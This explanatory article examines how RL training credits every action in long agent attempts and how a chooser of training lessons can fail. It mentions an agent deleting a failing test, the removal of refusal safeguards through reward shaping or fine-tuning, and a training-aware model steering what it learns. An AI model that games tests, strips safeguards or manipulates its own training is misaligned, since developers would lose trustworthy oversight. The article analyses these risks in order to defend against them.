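An agent that repairs a program may read files, run tests and edit code for thousands of actions before it receives a single reward. Standard GRPO gives every action in the attempt the same credit. If the agent also deletes a failing test, the update reinforces the deletion as much as the repair.

Over many attempts, the updates to actions that appear equally often in successes and failures roughly cancel out, and actions that help to earn reward become more common. But a single update uses too few attempts to show which actions help. Suppose half of all attempts use a shortcut that raises their chance of success from 50% to 60%. Attempts with the shortcut then earn an average reward of 0.60, which is 0.05 above the overall average of 0.55. In a group of eight attempts, about four use the shortcut, and chance typically moves their average reward by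 about 0.25, five times that 0.05 difference.

A chooser that examined a single update would mostly measure random variation, even though thousands of similar updates would reliably teach the model a shortcut. The chooser could combine its measurements over many updates before deciding, but by then the model would have begun to learn the shortcut.

Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of them. Reading a configuration file, opening a network connection and uploading data all have ordinary uses, but together they might amount to stealing a password. If the chooser instead rejects the whole attempt, it also throws away any useful skill the attempt contained.

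Equal credit is part of how this kind of RL works, but its consequences for intentional design are inferred. Goodfire says that researchers have done little work on interpreting long attempts. A developer who suspects a particular action could return to the moment before it and have the model finish the task many times, with and without that action. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% would take about 400 completions of each kind, so the developer could test only a few actions this way.

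### Mistakes and misuse by the chooser

The person or model that selects the lessons works from descriptions, which can be wrong or incomplete. In the pipeline that Bhalla and colleagues built, for example, each description is based on a random sample of a group's examples. They point out that a group of requests for assistance may cover coding, maths and personal advice, and that some of the responses might help with self-harm. If 3% of a group is harmful, a random sample of 20 examples has a 54% chance of including no harmful ones. The person or model could then approve a lesson that sounds harmless without having seen the harmful examples.

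Even an accurate chooser would make many mistakes when dangerous lessons are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 lessons are dangerous, a chooser that rejects 95% of these and 2% of the good ones would reject 95 dangerous lessons and 1,998 good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous lessons | 5 | 95 |
| Good lessons | 97,902 | 1,998 |

About 95% of the rejected lessons are good. Someone who reviewed the rejections would see mostly mistakes and might reasonably make the chooser more lenient, which would let more dangerous lessons through. Reviewing the accepted lessons would not help much, because a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the five dangerous ones.

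A better test is to plant known bad lessons in the data and count how many the chooser accepts, though this measures only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. It might also reveal whether the chooser's errors are systematic. Unrelated errors let through varied lessons that may partly cancel out, but a chooser that always misjudges the same concept provides no protection against bad lessons about that concept.

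GPT-4o made errors of this kind when it graded the data that Xiao and Aranguri studied. Nobody appears to have measured how such errors build up under an automatic chooser.

People could also use the same tools to remove safeguards on purpose. Reward shaping works on any concept that has a score. If the concept is refusing harmful requests, subtracting its score from the reward trains the model to comply with them. Someone could also misuse Kowal and colleagues' rankings by training a model on only the examples ranked most harmful.

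People can remove safeguards without these tools. Springer and colleagues cite work in which fewer than 100 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions sharply reduced two models' refusals of harmful prompts. More precise tools might make the damage harder to notice, because someone could weaken one safeguard while leaving the others and the model's general ability intact. This is conjecture, but it is a reason for outside testers to compare each safeguard before and after training, and for developers to record every lesson they remove or reverse.

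Another conjecture is that a model aware of its training could behave in ways that influence what it learns. Developers might detect this by comparing its behaviour when it has reason to think it is in training with its behaviour when it has no such reason.
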